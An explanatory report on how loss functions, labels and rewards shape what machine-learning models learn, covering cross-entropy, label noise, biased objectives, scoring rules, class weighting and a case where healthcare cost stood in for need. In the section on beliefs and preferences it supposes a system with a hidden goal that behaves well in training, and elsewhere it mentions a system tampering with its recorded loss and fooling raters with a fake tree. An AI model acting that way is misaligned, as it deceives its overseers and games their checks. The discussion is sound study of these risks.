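# Loss Functions as the Only Grounding Signal for AI Systems, and What Happens When the Objective Is Wrong

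## What is a loss function, and what does grounding mean?

A loss function is the formula that scores a machine-learning model's output during training. *What is a Loss Function?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, defines it as a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are "compared to the actual correct values", so a worse model gets a larger number. Training changes the model to reduce this number. Most of what a modern AI system can do, from sorting photographs to writing code, comes from repeating this procedure an enormous number of times.

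The glossary's definition assumes that the correct values are available. In practice, a computer compares the prediction with a recorded answer, which may be wrong whether it came from a person, a sensor or another program. If the loss is the only thing that corrects the model, nothing in training corrects errors in the loss itself or in the recorded answers. The sections below examine how far that condition holds and what happens to a model when the answers or the loss formula are wrong.

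### Weights, predictions and loss

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The network multiplies them by its own numbers, called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple non-linear functions, and repeats this layer after layer until it reaches an output. The weights usually start out random, and training changes them.

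*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the example of a model that must classify a tiny image as a cat, chicken or dog. The model computes a raw score for each class. A function called softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all three exponentials. The results are positive numbers that add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities, and they are the model's prediction. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeled class. The loss is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as it approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

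Even in the textbook case, training relies on a substitute for accuracy. A small change in the weights usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so counting mistakes doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Training uses cross-entropy instead because it varies smoothly with the weights.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The backpropagation algorithm computes the whole list efficiently by working backwards from the output. The update then subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, and training continues with the next batch of examples.

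### One update, worked through

For softmax with cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw scores is the prediction minus the label. The label is a row of zeros with a single 1 at the class the annotator chose.

Suppose a photograph shows a chicken and the model gives probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to cat, chicken and dog. The label is chicken, or (0, 1, 0). The loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61, and the gradient on the scores is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Training moves against the gradient, so the score for cat falls, the score for chicken rises and the score for dog falls a little. One step of size 1 on the scores themselves would raise the probability of chicken from 0.20 to 0.50. Real training takes far smaller steps and changes the weights, which shift the scores indirectly.

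If an annotator mistakenly labels the same photograph "dog", the label becomes (0, 0, 1), the loss is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30, and the gradient is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). The annotator could also make the same mistake as the model and write "cat".

| Label on the chicken photograph | Loss before | Gradient on the scores | Probability of the labelled class, before and after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken (true) | 1.61 | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) | 0.20 → 0.50 | 0.69 |
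| Dog (false) | 2.30 | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) | 0.10 → 0.32 | 1.12 |
| Cat (false) | 0.36 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.24 |

The calculation works the same way in every row, and every update lowers the loss. A low loss means only that the model's output agrees with the label. The lowest loss in the table comes from a false label, "cat", which matches the error the model was already making, so the update reinforces that error.

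Backpropagation carries the gradient above from the scores to the weights using only the input and the current weights. The input includes the pixels of a chicken, but only the label connects them to the word "chicken", so the update is computed the same way whether the label is true or false. A single annotation error rarely does much harm, because other photographs of chickens with the right label counteract its effect on the weights. But this correction depends on other labels, and it works only if their errors don't all shift the weights in the same direction.

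### Representation, pretraining and post-training

Each layer between a network's input and output produces a set of numbers, which together form that layer's representation of the input. Training uses backpropagation to adjust the weights in every layer, so these representations take whatever form helped to lower the loss, without a programmer designing them.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how this works in a large language model. The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and encodes each as a vector, a long list of numbers. It then estimates a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares this estimate with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that are close together.

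This first stage is called pretraining, and for models of the early 2020s it used hundreds of billions of words. It has the same form as the cat-and-chicken problem, but with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens instead of three animals. The text itself supplies the labels, so nobody has to add them. Each label accurately records what somebody wrote, even if what they wrote is false. If a web page wrongly states "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the label is "Sydney", and the model is updated as in the table.

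In post-training, which comes next, developers train the model further on demonstrations of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards. Training on demonstrations can use the same cross-entropy loss. A reward is a number that scores an output without supplying a right answer to compare it with. Training on rewards is called reinforcement learning, and it tries to increase the reward, which is the same as decreasing a loss equal to the negative of the reward. In the simplest methods, the model produces an output and is updated as though that output were the label, with the update multiplied by the reward, so outputs that score well become more probable.

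Some rewards come from a program, such as one that runs code and checks the result. For most writing no such program exists, and people are too slow to grade every attempt. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. People compare pairs of answers, and the network assigns each answer a score. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, applies a softmax to the two scores to get the probability of each choice. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates it with a shopper who chooses between apples and oranges. Cross-entropy then compares these probabilities with people's actual choices. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores and cannot show whether both answers were bad. This method is called reinforcement learning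 from human feedback, or RLHF. If many raters share a misjudgement, it enters training first as a label for the reward model and then as a reward for the language model.

Researchers often use "loss function" loosely for everything that training optimises, including the loss or reward, the labels or graders behind it, and the weight of each example. It is clearer to call all of this the objective and keep "loss function" for the formula. In the case of the tired annotator, the objective was wrong even though the formula was correct.

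### Two senses of grounding

In cognitive science, "grounding" has long referred to how symbols get their meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean something to the system itself and not only to the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains characters using only more characters, so the learner never connects a word to the thing it refers to, such as a horse. In a footnote, he added that all of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary, which is close to the situation of a model trained on text alone.

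Harnad proposed attaching elementary names to sensory representations. Once "horse" and "stripes" each pick out the right things, a system can ground "zebra" by defining it as a horse with stripes. He suggested that a neural network could learn the elementary names by adjusting its weights in response to images and feedback on what they are called.

The problem has outlived the systems he had in mind. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents text as ungrounded in Harnad's sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the difficulty for networks that compute with vectors, and they find five uses of the word in the literature:

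- reference to things in the world
- links to sensory and motor representations
- relations between words
- common ground between speakers
- connection to a store of facts

They hold that reference is the kind of grounding that meaning depends on, and they argue that some language models achieve it, particularly after RLHF. The best-known expression of the opposing intuition is a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). An octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and begins to answer in their place, though it has never encountered the objects they write about, such as coconuts.

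Grounding can also mean correction. In this sense, a grounding signal is any information from outside the model that can change an internal state when that state is wrong. A belief can refer to something real and still need correction. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia is referring to the real city, and an atlas could correct the mistake. In Harnad's network, reference and correction are connected because the feedback that corrects the network also affects what its words refer to. If the person who supplies the feedback calls every mule a horse, the network will attach "horse" to a class of real animals that includes mules. This is still an improvement on a dictionary, which connects words only to other words. From here on, this report is mainly about correction and discusses reference only where it bears on correction.

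### Misspecified and biased objectives

An objective is misspecified when its best solution is not what its designers wanted. For example, the managers of a call centre might want callers' problems solved but rank staff by how short their calls are. Staff could then get the top score by hanging up immediately. Call length is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and measuring it more accurately would not fix the objective.

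A biased objective is a misspecified one whose errors lean consistently in one direction. Suppose a baker learns to judge flour by hand, checking every guess against a kitchen scale that reads 50 grams heavy. Each check moves the baker's guesses towards the scale's reading, and after a thousand checks they match it and are 50 grams too high. If the scale's errors had been random, as often light as heavy, the same thousand checks would have trained the baker well.

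Learning theory makes the difference between the two scales exact. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, separates a classifier's risk, which is how often it errs against the truth, from its disagreement rate, which is how often it differs from the labels it was given. A learner with faulty labels can measure only the disagreement rate. Suppose there are two classes and chance flips each label with the same probability η, below one half. A classifier with risk R disagrees with the label either when it errs and the label is intact, or when it is right and the label has flipped. That adds up to

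R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + (1 − 2η)R.

The result rises with R, so the better classifier still disagrees with fewer labels on average. If one label in five is wrong, a classifier with 5% true error disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one with 15% true error disagrees with 29%. The noise shrinks the gap from ten percentage points to six, so a learner needs more examples to detect it. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) calls this property "immunity", because a learner can ignore the noise and still arrive at the best classifier. Immunity applies to the choice of class but not to the probability attached to it, which is a matter of calibration covered in "Why is a model confident when it is wrong?".

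Errors don't cancel out when they all go in the same direction. Suppose the staff who label email for a spam filter never mark legitimate email as spam, but label as legitimate six in ten of the fraudulent messages that imitate a certain bank. No opposite mistakes offset these. A sample of a hundred such messages will contain about sixty false labels, and a sample of a million will contain about six hundred thousand, so a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong proportion.

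Not every lean is strong enough to change which class is most likely. When one is, Zhu and colleagues prove that some error remains at any sample size. If the labels carry no usable signal for a fraction ε of the inputs, with K classes, then in the worst case any method that uses only those labels will have an error rate at least (1 − 1/K)ε higher than that of the best possible classifier. With three classes and a tenth of the inputs affected, that is nearly seven percentage points of extra error. Avoiding it requires a further assumption or information that the labels do not contain.

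Labels used in practice tend to contain both random and systematic errors. Diochnos lists crowdsourcing, hand-written labelling rules and automated labelling among the sources that "may be both noisy and systematically biased". Labels that one model produces to train another are a particular worry, because the first model may be wrong more than half the time on some parts of the domain.

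## Is the loss the only thing that ties a model to the world?

The claim that only the loss ties a model to the world rests on a short argument:

1. Training changes a model's weights only through the gradient of the loss.
2. A distinction that never affects the loss never affects the gradient, so training cannot correct a model that gets it wrong.
3. The loss compares an output with a recorded answer, or takes a score from a grader. Whether the answer or score is right makes no difference to the calculation.
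4. Training therefore cannot detect an error in its own objective.

The conclusion is nearly right, but the argument for it relies on a stronger premise than necessary. Several things besides the loss shape a trained model, and some of them carry information about the world.

### What else shapes the weights

Taken literally, the opening premise is false. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. With a learning rate η, a decay strength λ and a gradient g, the update for a weight w is

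w ← w − η(g + λw).

If a weight has no effect on the loss, its gradient g is zero, but weight decay still multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. With ηλ at 0.001, about 37% of the weight remains after a thousand steps. Textbooks often write weight decay as an extra term in the loss, so the premise still holds formally. But that term depends only on the weights, so it changes the model without using any information about the world.

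The network's architecture, its random starting weights, the order of the examples and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) also affect what the model learns. Together they give the learner an inductive bias, a tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

Suppose a very small model detects chickens from two features, a chicken-shaped outline and grass, each recorded as 1 or 0. Its score is a weighted sum of the two features. The target is 1 for a chicken and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the squared difference between score and target. In the training photographs, every chicken stands on grass, and no other picture contains either feature. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore give a loss of zero. The two weights also receive the same gradient at every step, so training never changes the gap between them.

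| Starting weights (outline, grass) | Final weights | Training loss | Score for a chicken on concrete | Score for an empty lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

All three models achieve a perfect training loss, but they disagree about every photograph in which the two features do not match. Their starting weights determined which solution each one reached. Weight decay would slowly move all three towards equal weights on the two features, which is no more correct. Adding a correctly labelled photograph of a chicken on concrete to the training data would help, because only weights of 1 and 0 fit both that photograph and the others.

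The example supports the second premise, but a model that receives no correction on some distinction may still get it right. A network trained to add small numbers may add larger ones correctly because the procedure it learned happens to extend to them. Architecture can also help, as in the many image networks that apply the same filters at every position in a picture and so can often recognise a chicken in a corner where no training photograph had one. Their designers built in the fact that objects stay the same when they move. This ties the model to the world independently of the loss, but it is fixed before training starts, and training would not have corrected the architecture if the designers had been mistaken. How often large networks settle on the right structure is an empirical question, and the section "Can a model reach a low loss with the wrong internal structure?" covers the experiments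 on planetary orbits and on the convergence of representations.

### Can training detect a wrong answer?

Two hospitals could each train a model on X-rays and, by coincidence, use identical image files, labels, code and random seeds. At the first hospital, the labels match the patients' real conditions. At the second, the patients have a disease that doesn't show up on X-rays, and the radiologist has marked them all as healthy. Every gradient is the same in both runs, so the finished models have identical weights, but only the first hospital's model is right about its patients.

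This version of the argument doesn't need to assume that only the loss changes the weights. Architecture, initialisation and weight decay are the same at both hospitals, so they can't make the two models differ. If two situations produce the same inputs and the same recorded answers or scores, training produces the same model in both.

Some labelling errors can be detected from the data. A learner that favours simple rules may never fit one wrong label among a thousand right ones, and so give a better answer than the annotator did. But this relies on the assumption that the majority of labels are right, which can't be confirmed from the labels themselves. If the thousand were wrong and the one right, the same tendency would hurt the learner.

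### Do the data provide their own contact with the world?

One objection is that a model's training data come from the world, so the loss can't be the only link. Coelho Mollo and Millière develop this point for text. People write about things they have seen, measured or heard about, and the patterns in their writing reflect those things. For instance, words for similar colours may occur together more often than words for dissimilar ones. A model that learns the patterns of language can therefore learn some of the structure of the world.

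Liétard and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models' representations of cities and countries carry geographical information. From these representations, they could predict GPS coordinates and whether two countries share a border better than chance, and larger models gave better results. The models had learned this rough geography by predicting text about places, without being trained on a map as such.

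The usual reply is that a model learns from data only through the loss, which compares the model's predictions with the data. Suppose developers leave every sentence about Australia in the training text but give the words in those sentences zero weight in the loss. The model still processes the sentences, but it learns nothing from them because their gradient is zero.

The reply is correct about the mechanism, but the data still matter. A loss formula without data contains no information about Australia either. Cross-entropy is the same formula whether the text is an encyclopedia or random characters, but a model can learn geography only from the encyclopedia. The data supply the content, and the loss determines which parts of it change the weights. This is a reason to count the labels and the weighting of examples as part of the objective, as this report does. If "the loss" means only the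 formula, the claim that it alone ties a model to the world is false.

### Can a deployed model correct itself from new evidence?

A trained model can also take in information that was never in its training data. A user can paste in a page from an atlas, and a coding system can run a program and read the error message. This input changes the model's answers without changing its weights. When a model picks up a task from its input, researchers call it in-context learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed language models several colour names with their numerical codes, then asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, did well. Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite work finding that in-context learning can function like a temporary form of gradient descent.

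Defenders of the original claim answer that the model also learned during training how to use evidence. If human raters consistently preferred answers that agreed with the user, the model may discount an atlas page that contradicts the user, and the evidence may then fail to correct the effects of the wrong objective.

Evidence in the context can also tie a model to the world, even though training shapes how the model responds to it. A thermometer's maker decides how it will respond to heat, but it can still show a temperature the maker didn't expect. Similarly, a model that has learned to read atlases can use a page in its context to answer correctly about a border that moved after training ended. The page is then a temporary grounding signal. Once it is gone, the model relies on its weights again, and the old error returns unless someone trains the model on the correction.

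### Beliefs and preferences

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that feedback from the world corrects a system's beliefs far more reliably than its preferences. A false belief about physics or human psychology is likely to spoil predictions in many areas, so training has many opportunities to remove it. But a system with the wrong preferences may predict just as well as one with the right ones. For example, caring less about people need not make it worse at astronomy. On this view, developers can get accurate beliefs by training a system on a wide range of simple tasks, but they need to specify the right preferences separately and carefully.

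The contrast came up again in the debate on Matthew Barnett's 2023 post about how well language models understand human values. A critic replied that training discourages whatever the loss penalises, so if half of the training examples reward good conduct, a bad preference that shows up in behaviour is penalised as much as a false belief. The critic also expected the feedback to become more detailed as training continues. For example, a model that has learned never to lie would lose reward in the rare cases where its trainers think a lie is justified, and so would learn the exceptions.

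A defender of Yudkowsky's position answered by imagining a system whose developers want it to play Atari games well and to fill the universe with diamond. If the system wants to calculate digits of pi but believes that making diamonds is the best way to achieve that, it will behave just as its developers hope, and training will have nothing to correct. The defender added that getting better at one game tends to help with others but doesn't make the system care about diamonds. A system that had acquired half of the goal, such as a liking for carbon atoms, would also be under no extra pressure to acquire the rest.

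The critic is right about how training works. Backpropagation handles an error about Australia and an error about honesty in the same way, and neither correction comes directly from the world. Training corrects a language model's belief about the capital of Australia using what people wrote, so if everyone wrote "Sydney", the false belief would have the lower loss. This reply does not refute the example of the pi-calculating system, because that system's hidden goal never affects its behaviour in training. The example has the same form as the choice between outline and grass. False beliefs can also escape correction in this way if nothing in the training data depends on them.

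Yudkowsky's contrast still holds in one respect, which is where the answers come from. When a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature, a thermometer supplies the answer regardless of anyone's opinion, and a false answer would conflict with thousands of related measurements. When a model learns how to behave, the answer is usually a person's judgement, often with no instrument to check it against. Errors in the objective are therefore more likely and harder to notice for preferences than for weather, but many factual questions also depend on human judgement and have the same weakness.

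### Four uses of the word "loss"

The debate is harder to follow because people use "loss" for different things. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, separated four uses:

- the computation that physically runs during training, such as a line of code that calculates cross-entropy
- the mathematical function that the code is meant to implement, together with an idealised dataset
- a supposed representation of a goal, as when someone hopes to find a loss "aligned with" writing good novels
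- something that a trained system itself wants to minimise

The difference between the code and the mathematical function matters when there is a bug. If a programmer leaves out a minus sign, training follows the code, even if the formula on paper is correct.

Turner recommended keeping these two uses and dropping the idea that a loss represents a goal. The loss is part of a process that changes a network, and a low loss on the training examples doesn't settle how the network reasons or what it will do elsewhere. He thought developers should describe how they want the system to think and explain why training on a particular loss would produce that thinking. He also wanted anyone who says a system "wants" low loss to explain what they mean. A system that wants to predict well differs from one that wants the loss recorded in the computer's memory to be a small number, and the second might try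 to change that number directly.

Some researchers who replied to Turner still found it useful to ask whether bad behaviour would receive a high loss. If it would, training should reduce that behaviour, given enough time. If it wouldn't, the developers have a problem however the system works internally. This question fits the earlier definition of a misspecified objective, which doesn't depend on what the model wants.

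### Does training decide what internal states are about?

Several philosophers think training history determines what a model's internal states represent, as well as how accurate they are. The idea comes from biology, where the function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping blood is why hearts survived natural selection. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) extends this to neural networks. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and alters those that don't. The function of a preserved feature is to produce the effect that led training to preserve it.

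His example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Some pattern of activity inside it may correlate with pictures of pandas. Training strengthens the connection between this pattern and the output "panda" because the correlation makes the output match the label. This gives the pattern a function, which it can perform badly, for instance by responding to a picture of a badger.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a similar account to explain how a language model's states could refer to things outside language. A state must carry information about something in the world, and selection or learning must have favoured the state because it carries that information. Pretraining has an obvious difficulty meeting the second requirement, because success at its immediate task, predicting tokens, depends on text. They argue that RLHF can meet it. When raters reward truthful answers, a model's success depends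 on facts about the world, so a state that helps it answer truthfully can come to represent those facts.

The argument assumes that the raters know the truth. If they are consistently wrong about some subject, training favours whatever agrees with them. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a post on an AI alignment forum, gives the example of people deciding whether something is a tree by a procedure that a good fake can fool. A model predicts what people will call a tree better by learning that procedure, including its mistakes, than by learning what is really a tree. Live human feedback doesn't remove the difficulty, because a person who asks for a tree to be cut down may be satisfied by a system that fells it and puts up one made of papier-mâché. The post's more hopeful possibility is that "really a tree" is so useful for predicting everything else that a model learns it anyway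 and uses it because that is easier than modelling people's procedure.

The function-based view oddly implies that a model trained on a biased objective can be wrong by our standards without making a mistake by the standard its training set. Suppose again that every annotator calls mules horses. A state that responds to both animals produces outputs that always match the labels, so training preserved it because it responds to both. Responding to a mule is therefore part of the state's function, even though we would count it as an error.

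If annotators instead mislabel a few mules and a few horses at random, a state that tracks real horses will still match most labels, and this success explains why it persists. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a representation can even be wrong most of the time. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator, but the reaction still represents a predator. What a state represents therefore depends on which successes kept it in place. A consistent bias can remove all the cases in which tracking the truth would have worked better than tracking the annotators.

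Butlin also distinguishes functions from goals. In supervised learning, where each input comes with a correct answer, a network's features acquire functions. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs affect what happens next, and the learning process favours outputs that lead to more reward later. He holds that the whole system then has a goal and counts as a minimal agent. On this account, a wrong label can give a feature the wrong function, and a wrong reward can give the whole system the wrong goal. Butlin doesn't mean that the system has the goal in mind, so his account needn't conflict with Turner's warning.

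The main objection to these theories is that meaning does not seem to depend on history. Philosophers illustrate it with a "swampman", an exact replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. It would talk and act like the original, but it has no history of learning. Butlin accepts that it would not at first be an agent. The equivalent for AI is a file of random numbers that happens to match a trained model's weights. A model with those weights would answer every question as the trained model does, yet on the historical view its states would represent nothing. Many people find that hard to believe, since no test of the two models could tell them apart.

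Others doubt that training supplies meaning at all. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference is the relevant kind of grounding, but considers the problem unsolved. Wolfgang Stegemann, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, argues that meaning comes from the people who write the training text, choose the targets and interpret the outputs. He argues that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and thinks more complicated causes make no difference in principle. Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer, in their paper, is that dependence on other people is normal. Most of us know of enriched uranium only from others, but our thoughts are still about uranium.

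We can understand correction without settling these questions, because the random file and the trained model would give the same wrong answers, and further training would change them in the same way. But the function-based view is a reason for caution when looking inside a network. A state that responds to horses in most tests may have acquired a different function from the one its designers intended, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that some of a model's contents may not match any human concept.

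### A narrower claim

The loss, applied to particular data and labels, is arguably the main corrective signal in training, but it is not the only cause of what a model learns. The data provide the information that the loss turns into changes in the weights. When several solutions have the same loss, the architecture, initialisation and optimiser help determine which one the model learns, and it may be a good one. After training, evidence can correct an answer for as long as it stays in the context.

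People can still find an error in the objective, but they need either information that the objective doesn't contain or an assumption about which answers to trust. At the second hospital, a biopsy could reveal the disease that the radiologist missed. The result would change the model only if someone used it to correct the labels or gave it to the model as new evidence. The section "What can correct a model when its objective is wrong?" covers ways to add such information.

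## What does a model learn when its loss is skewed?

Two loss functions can have different best predictions for the same data, so what a model learns depends on which one is used, even when every recorded answer is accurate. Developers can shift the best prediction further by giving some examples extra weight, and labellers can shift it by making more mistakes in one direction than the other. In simple cases we can calculate the shift exactly.

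### Mean, median or quantile

Suppose a plumber's last five jobs took 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 hours, and a model with no other information has to predict the length of the next one. Training searches for the prediction with the lowest average loss over the five jobs. Pinball loss, one possible loss function, multiplies the size of an underestimate by a chosen fraction τ and the size of an overestimate by 1 − τ. With τ at 0.75, an underestimate adds three times as much loss as an overestimate of the same size.

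| Prediction | Squared error | Absolute error | Pinball loss, τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59 | 4.2 | 2.85 |
| 4 hours | 54 | 4.4 | 2.70 |
| 6 hours | 50 | 5.6 | 2.80 |

The mean, 6 hours, gives the lowest squared error, and the median, 3 hours, gives the lowest absolute error. Pinball loss is lowest at 4 hours, the 0.75 quantile, where about three quarters of the outcomes are at or below that value.

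Under squared error, a job's influence on the prediction grows with its distance from the prediction, so the best prediction is the mean, where the overestimates and underestimates have equal totals. Under absolute error, every job has the same influence, so the best prediction is the median, with as many jobs above it as below. Pinball loss with τ at 0.75 gives jobs above the prediction three times the influence of jobs below it, so the best prediction is the 0.75 quantile. If the longest job had taken 200 hours, the mean would be 42, but the median and the 0.75 quantile would not change.

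Huber loss is a compromise that squares small errors and counts large ones in proportion to their size. If it switches between the two at an error of 3 hours, the best prediction for the plumber is 3.25. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) treats the losses for quantiles and means as the two extremes of the generalized Huber family.

None of these predictions is wrong in itself. A plumber needs the mean to estimate the income from a hundred similar jobs, but may prefer a quantile when telling the next customer what time to expect a visit. Problems arise when the people who choose the loss and the people who use the prediction have different quantities in mind.

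*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how misleading forecast scores can be. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A statistician knew the process that generated the values and always predicted the true mean. An optimist predicted 5 every day, and a pessimist predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides the error by the forecast.

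The statistician could have beaten both by adapting the forecast to the loss. The best forecast was 0.455 times the mean for absolute error and 2.366 times the mean for relative error, so the same knowledge leads to forecasts that differ by a factor of more than five. For absolute percentage error, which divides by the actual value, the best strategy in this simulation was to forecast as close to zero as possible. Businesses have used this measure widely, and Gneiting cites a 1995 survey in which 52% of respondents relied on it.

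For some quantities, no loss function makes the correct value the unique best answer. Gneiting's example is conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance of the average financial loss in the worst cases. A developer therefore cannot train a model to predict it simply by choosing the right loss function.

### Losses that favour the true probability

Many models predict whether something will happen, so the outcome y is 1 or 0 and the prediction q is a probability. Suppose the event happens with probability p among cases that the model cannot tell apart. The expected log loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is

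−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Its slope is zero only at q = p, which is its minimum. The Brier score, the squared difference between q and the outcome, has the expected value

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

A loss is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the prediction q equals the event's true probability p. It is strictly proper if no other prediction does equally well. Absolute error isn't proper, because its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)q, which is lowest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half. A model trained on absolute error would therefore predict 0 for a one-in-ten risk, the same as for no risk.

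The extra log loss from predicting q instead of p is the KL divergence between the two, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A similar result holds for a language model choosing among thousands of tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) proves that a model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match observed frequencies, exactly when no systematic adjustment of its raw scores would lower its expected log loss. The proof uses the same gradient as the chicken photograph example, the prediction minus the label. If that difference doesn't average to zero over some group of cases, shifting the scores for that group lowers the loss.

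In all of these results, p is the frequency of the recorded label, whether or not the labels are right.

### Giving some examples more weight

Developers often give rare cases extra weight, for instance when only a few X-rays in a hundred show a disease. If each positive example counts w times as much as a negative one, the expected log loss becomes

−wp ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Setting the slope to zero gives wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and therefore

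q = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and w = 9, the prediction is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5, so a well-trained model will predict an even chance for something that happens one time in ten. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The weight multiplies the odds by w, so odds of 1 to 9 become 9 to 9.

The order of the predictions doesn't change, since a higher p always gives a higher q. Anyone who knows the weight can also undo it:

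p = q/(q + w(1 − q)).

A prediction of 0.5 with a weight of 9 goes back to 0.5/(0.5 + 4.5) = 0.1.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, prove the same result for a broad class of strictly proper losses, including the Brier score, and test it on pneumonia detection. They trained networks on a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of them labeled with pneumonia, using weights equivalent to counting a positive 1, 9 or 99 times as much as a negative. The largest weight was close to the one used in an earlier, well-known pneumonia detector. By the formula, a network trained with it would give an X-ray with a 2% chance of pneumonia a score of about 0.67.

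Only the unweighted networks gave scores that matched the frequency of pneumonia labels. The weighted scores were far too high, but they followed the predicted curve closely, and the inverse formula corrected them. Caplin and colleagues averaged 80 networks for each image, which probably helped, because single deep networks are often overconfident for other reasons. The formula also assumes that weighting changes a model's scores but not what it learns. With limited data, weighting may change both, as discussed in the next section, "How does a skewed loss change a model's internal representations?"

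Whether a weighted objective is misspecified depends on its purpose. If missing a case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, doctors should act on any risk above 10%, and a weighted model puts exactly those patients above 0.5. But the same model is badly biased if a doctor reads its output as the patient's chance of having pneumonia.

### Mistakes that go one way

Labelling errors can have a similar effect without anyone choosing it. Suppose doctors miss a share r of the patients who have a disease and record them as healthy, but never record a healthy patient as ill. A patient with probability p of having the disease then has probability (1 − r)p of receiving a positive label. Log loss favours the frequency of the label, so the prediction becomes

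q = (1 − r)p.

If doctors miss the same share of cases in every group, a model trained on their diagnoses underestimates every patient's risk by the same factor, and the order of the patients doesn't change. The missed cases matter more when that share differs between groups. Suppose doctors miss 10% of cases in one group and 50% in another, and each group has a patient with a 20% chance of having the disease. The model predicts 18% for the first patient and 10% for the second. If the clinic follows up everyone above 15%, only the first patient gets an appointment. Someone in the second group would need a true risk above 30% to get one.

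It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether a disease is rare or underdiagnosed. A group in which 20% of patients have the disease and doctors miss half the cases has the same proportion of positive labels as a group in which 10% have it and doctors miss none. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) makes the general point that either a rare condition or a low rate of labelling can explain a missing label.

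Researchers study this problem as learning from positive and unlabelled data, because a "negative" may only be a case that nobody labelled. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) defines the "label frequency" as the share of positives that are labelled, which here is 1 − r. Developers who know the label frequency can recover p by dividing the model's prediction by it. This works when every positive in the group has the same chance of being labelled.

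Developers can easily undo the weight in a loss because they chose it, but they usually have to estimate r. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) suggests using knowledge of the subject or carefully labelling a small random sample. Developers can also assume that some kind of case is always positive. If every patient with a certain test result has the disease and the model gives them 0.5, doctors must have missed half of them. But doctors are probably less likely to miss the obvious cases, so this method may underestimate how many of the others they missed.

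### When cost stood in for health

A label can be very skewed without harming the usual measures of accuracy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. The program used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. Health systems used this prediction as a measure of need.

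Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

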